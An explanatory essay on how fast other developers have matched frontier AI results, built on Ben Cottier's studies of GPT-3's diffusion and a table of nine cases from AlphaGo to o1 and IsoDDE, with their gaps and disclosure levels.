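In 2022, Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities investigated how other developers had caught up with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. OpenAI had published the method but not the weights or training software. According to Cottier's report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but the first team to copy GPT-3 deliberately, at Meta, published its OPT-175B only after 23 months.

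The gaps differ partly because Cottier defines replication strictly, requiring the copy to have an identical architecture and perform within 2% of the original. Gopher would count as a match in the looser sense used for the Go programs. DeepMind also kept quiet about Gopher, and Cottier estimates that it could have published nine months earlier than it did. Anyone relying on public announcements in 2021 would have thought DeepMind was still behind.

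He found that a shortage of computing had slowed other developers most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size. He estimates that the computing for GPT-3, including experiments, cost about $49 million (90% confidence interval: $15 million to $130 million), compared with about $6 million for Meta's copy two years later. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had tried to replicate GPT-3 with donated computing but had not succeeded.

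Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up other developers, ahead of sponsored computing and open-source software. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but in his view they lacked the insight that such models were useful and that making them bigger would reliably make them better.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this came from inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the excitement afterwards. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the company had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

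Cottier also noticed that the great surge of interest in GPT-3 came after the paper, when people began to post examples of what they had done with the model through OpenAI's paid service. Those posts revealed nothing new about the method, so any extra interest they created came from the demonstration. Cottier was very unsure, though, whether this had changed any leading developer's plans.

Since his study, OpenAI has stayed silent about how it trained o1, which fits his prediction, made with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would publish less about their language models. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3, but DeepSeek later let anyone download R1 on the day it announced the model.

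Developers have also trained models on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. Cottier looked at four ways for a model to spread: open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery. Distillation does not fit any of them well.

Catching up can also cost much less. DeepSeek later said that the computing for R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of a base model that cost less than $6 million. Both figures leave out most of the experiments. A team that already has a good base model can try a new training method fairly cheaply, whereas copying GPT-3 meant training an enormous network from scratch. This may explain more of how quickly DeepSeek produced R1 than anything OpenAI disclosed.

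### Nine cases side by side

The table counts from the public result to the first credible match, even if that match came after the developer had disclosed more.

| Result | Disclosure | First credible match | Gap in months | Independence | Quality of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Lee Sedol version), March 2016 | Result, with the method of an earlier version | Fine Art, spring 2017 | About 12 | Own code, based on the paper | Poor: different human opponents |
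| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Result; method from October 2017 | Possibly Fine Art, January 2018 | About 12 | Method public for the last three months | Poor: inferred from handicap games |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Method | ELF OpenGo, May 2018, for the smaller version only | 6–7 | Own code, published design | Fair: strong results against professionals, but no direct games |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Method | No full match known | – | – | Later programs took narrower tests |
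| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method | Gopher, December 2020; OPT-175B as a deliberate copy, May 2022 | 7; 23 | DeepMind had started before GPT-3; Meta followed the paper | Fair: shared benchmarks |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Outline; method and code from July 2021 | OpenFold, 2022 (RoseTTAFold came close in June 2021) | About 20 | Retrained the published design, with help from DeepMind's weights | Good: same proteins |
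| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Method; code from November 2024 | HelixFold3 and Chai-1, August and September 2024 | About 4 | Own code, based on the paper | Fair: developers' own tests; outside tests show rough parity by 2026 |
| o1, September 2024 | Thin outline | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Disputed: OpenAI alleges distillation | Fair: shared benchmarks, run by different companies |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | Result | None by October 2026 | More than 7 so far | – | Poor: outsiders cannot run IsoDDE |

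More disclosure did not always mean a shorter gap. A rival to o1 appeared within four months, although OpenAI had revealed very little about it. DeepMind published AlphaStar's method, but nobody fully matched the system in seven years. These two cases refute the claims that secrecy always protects a lead and that publishing a good paper always ends one. They can't show how much disclosure matters on average, because the cases also differ in cost, in the number of teams that tried and in what a second success was worth.

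The table can't show how often other teams match such results either. Seven of the nine results had at least a plausible match within two years, but even for a random sample of nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 40% to 97%. These nine were not chosen at random, and seven of the nine come from DeepMind or its spin-off.
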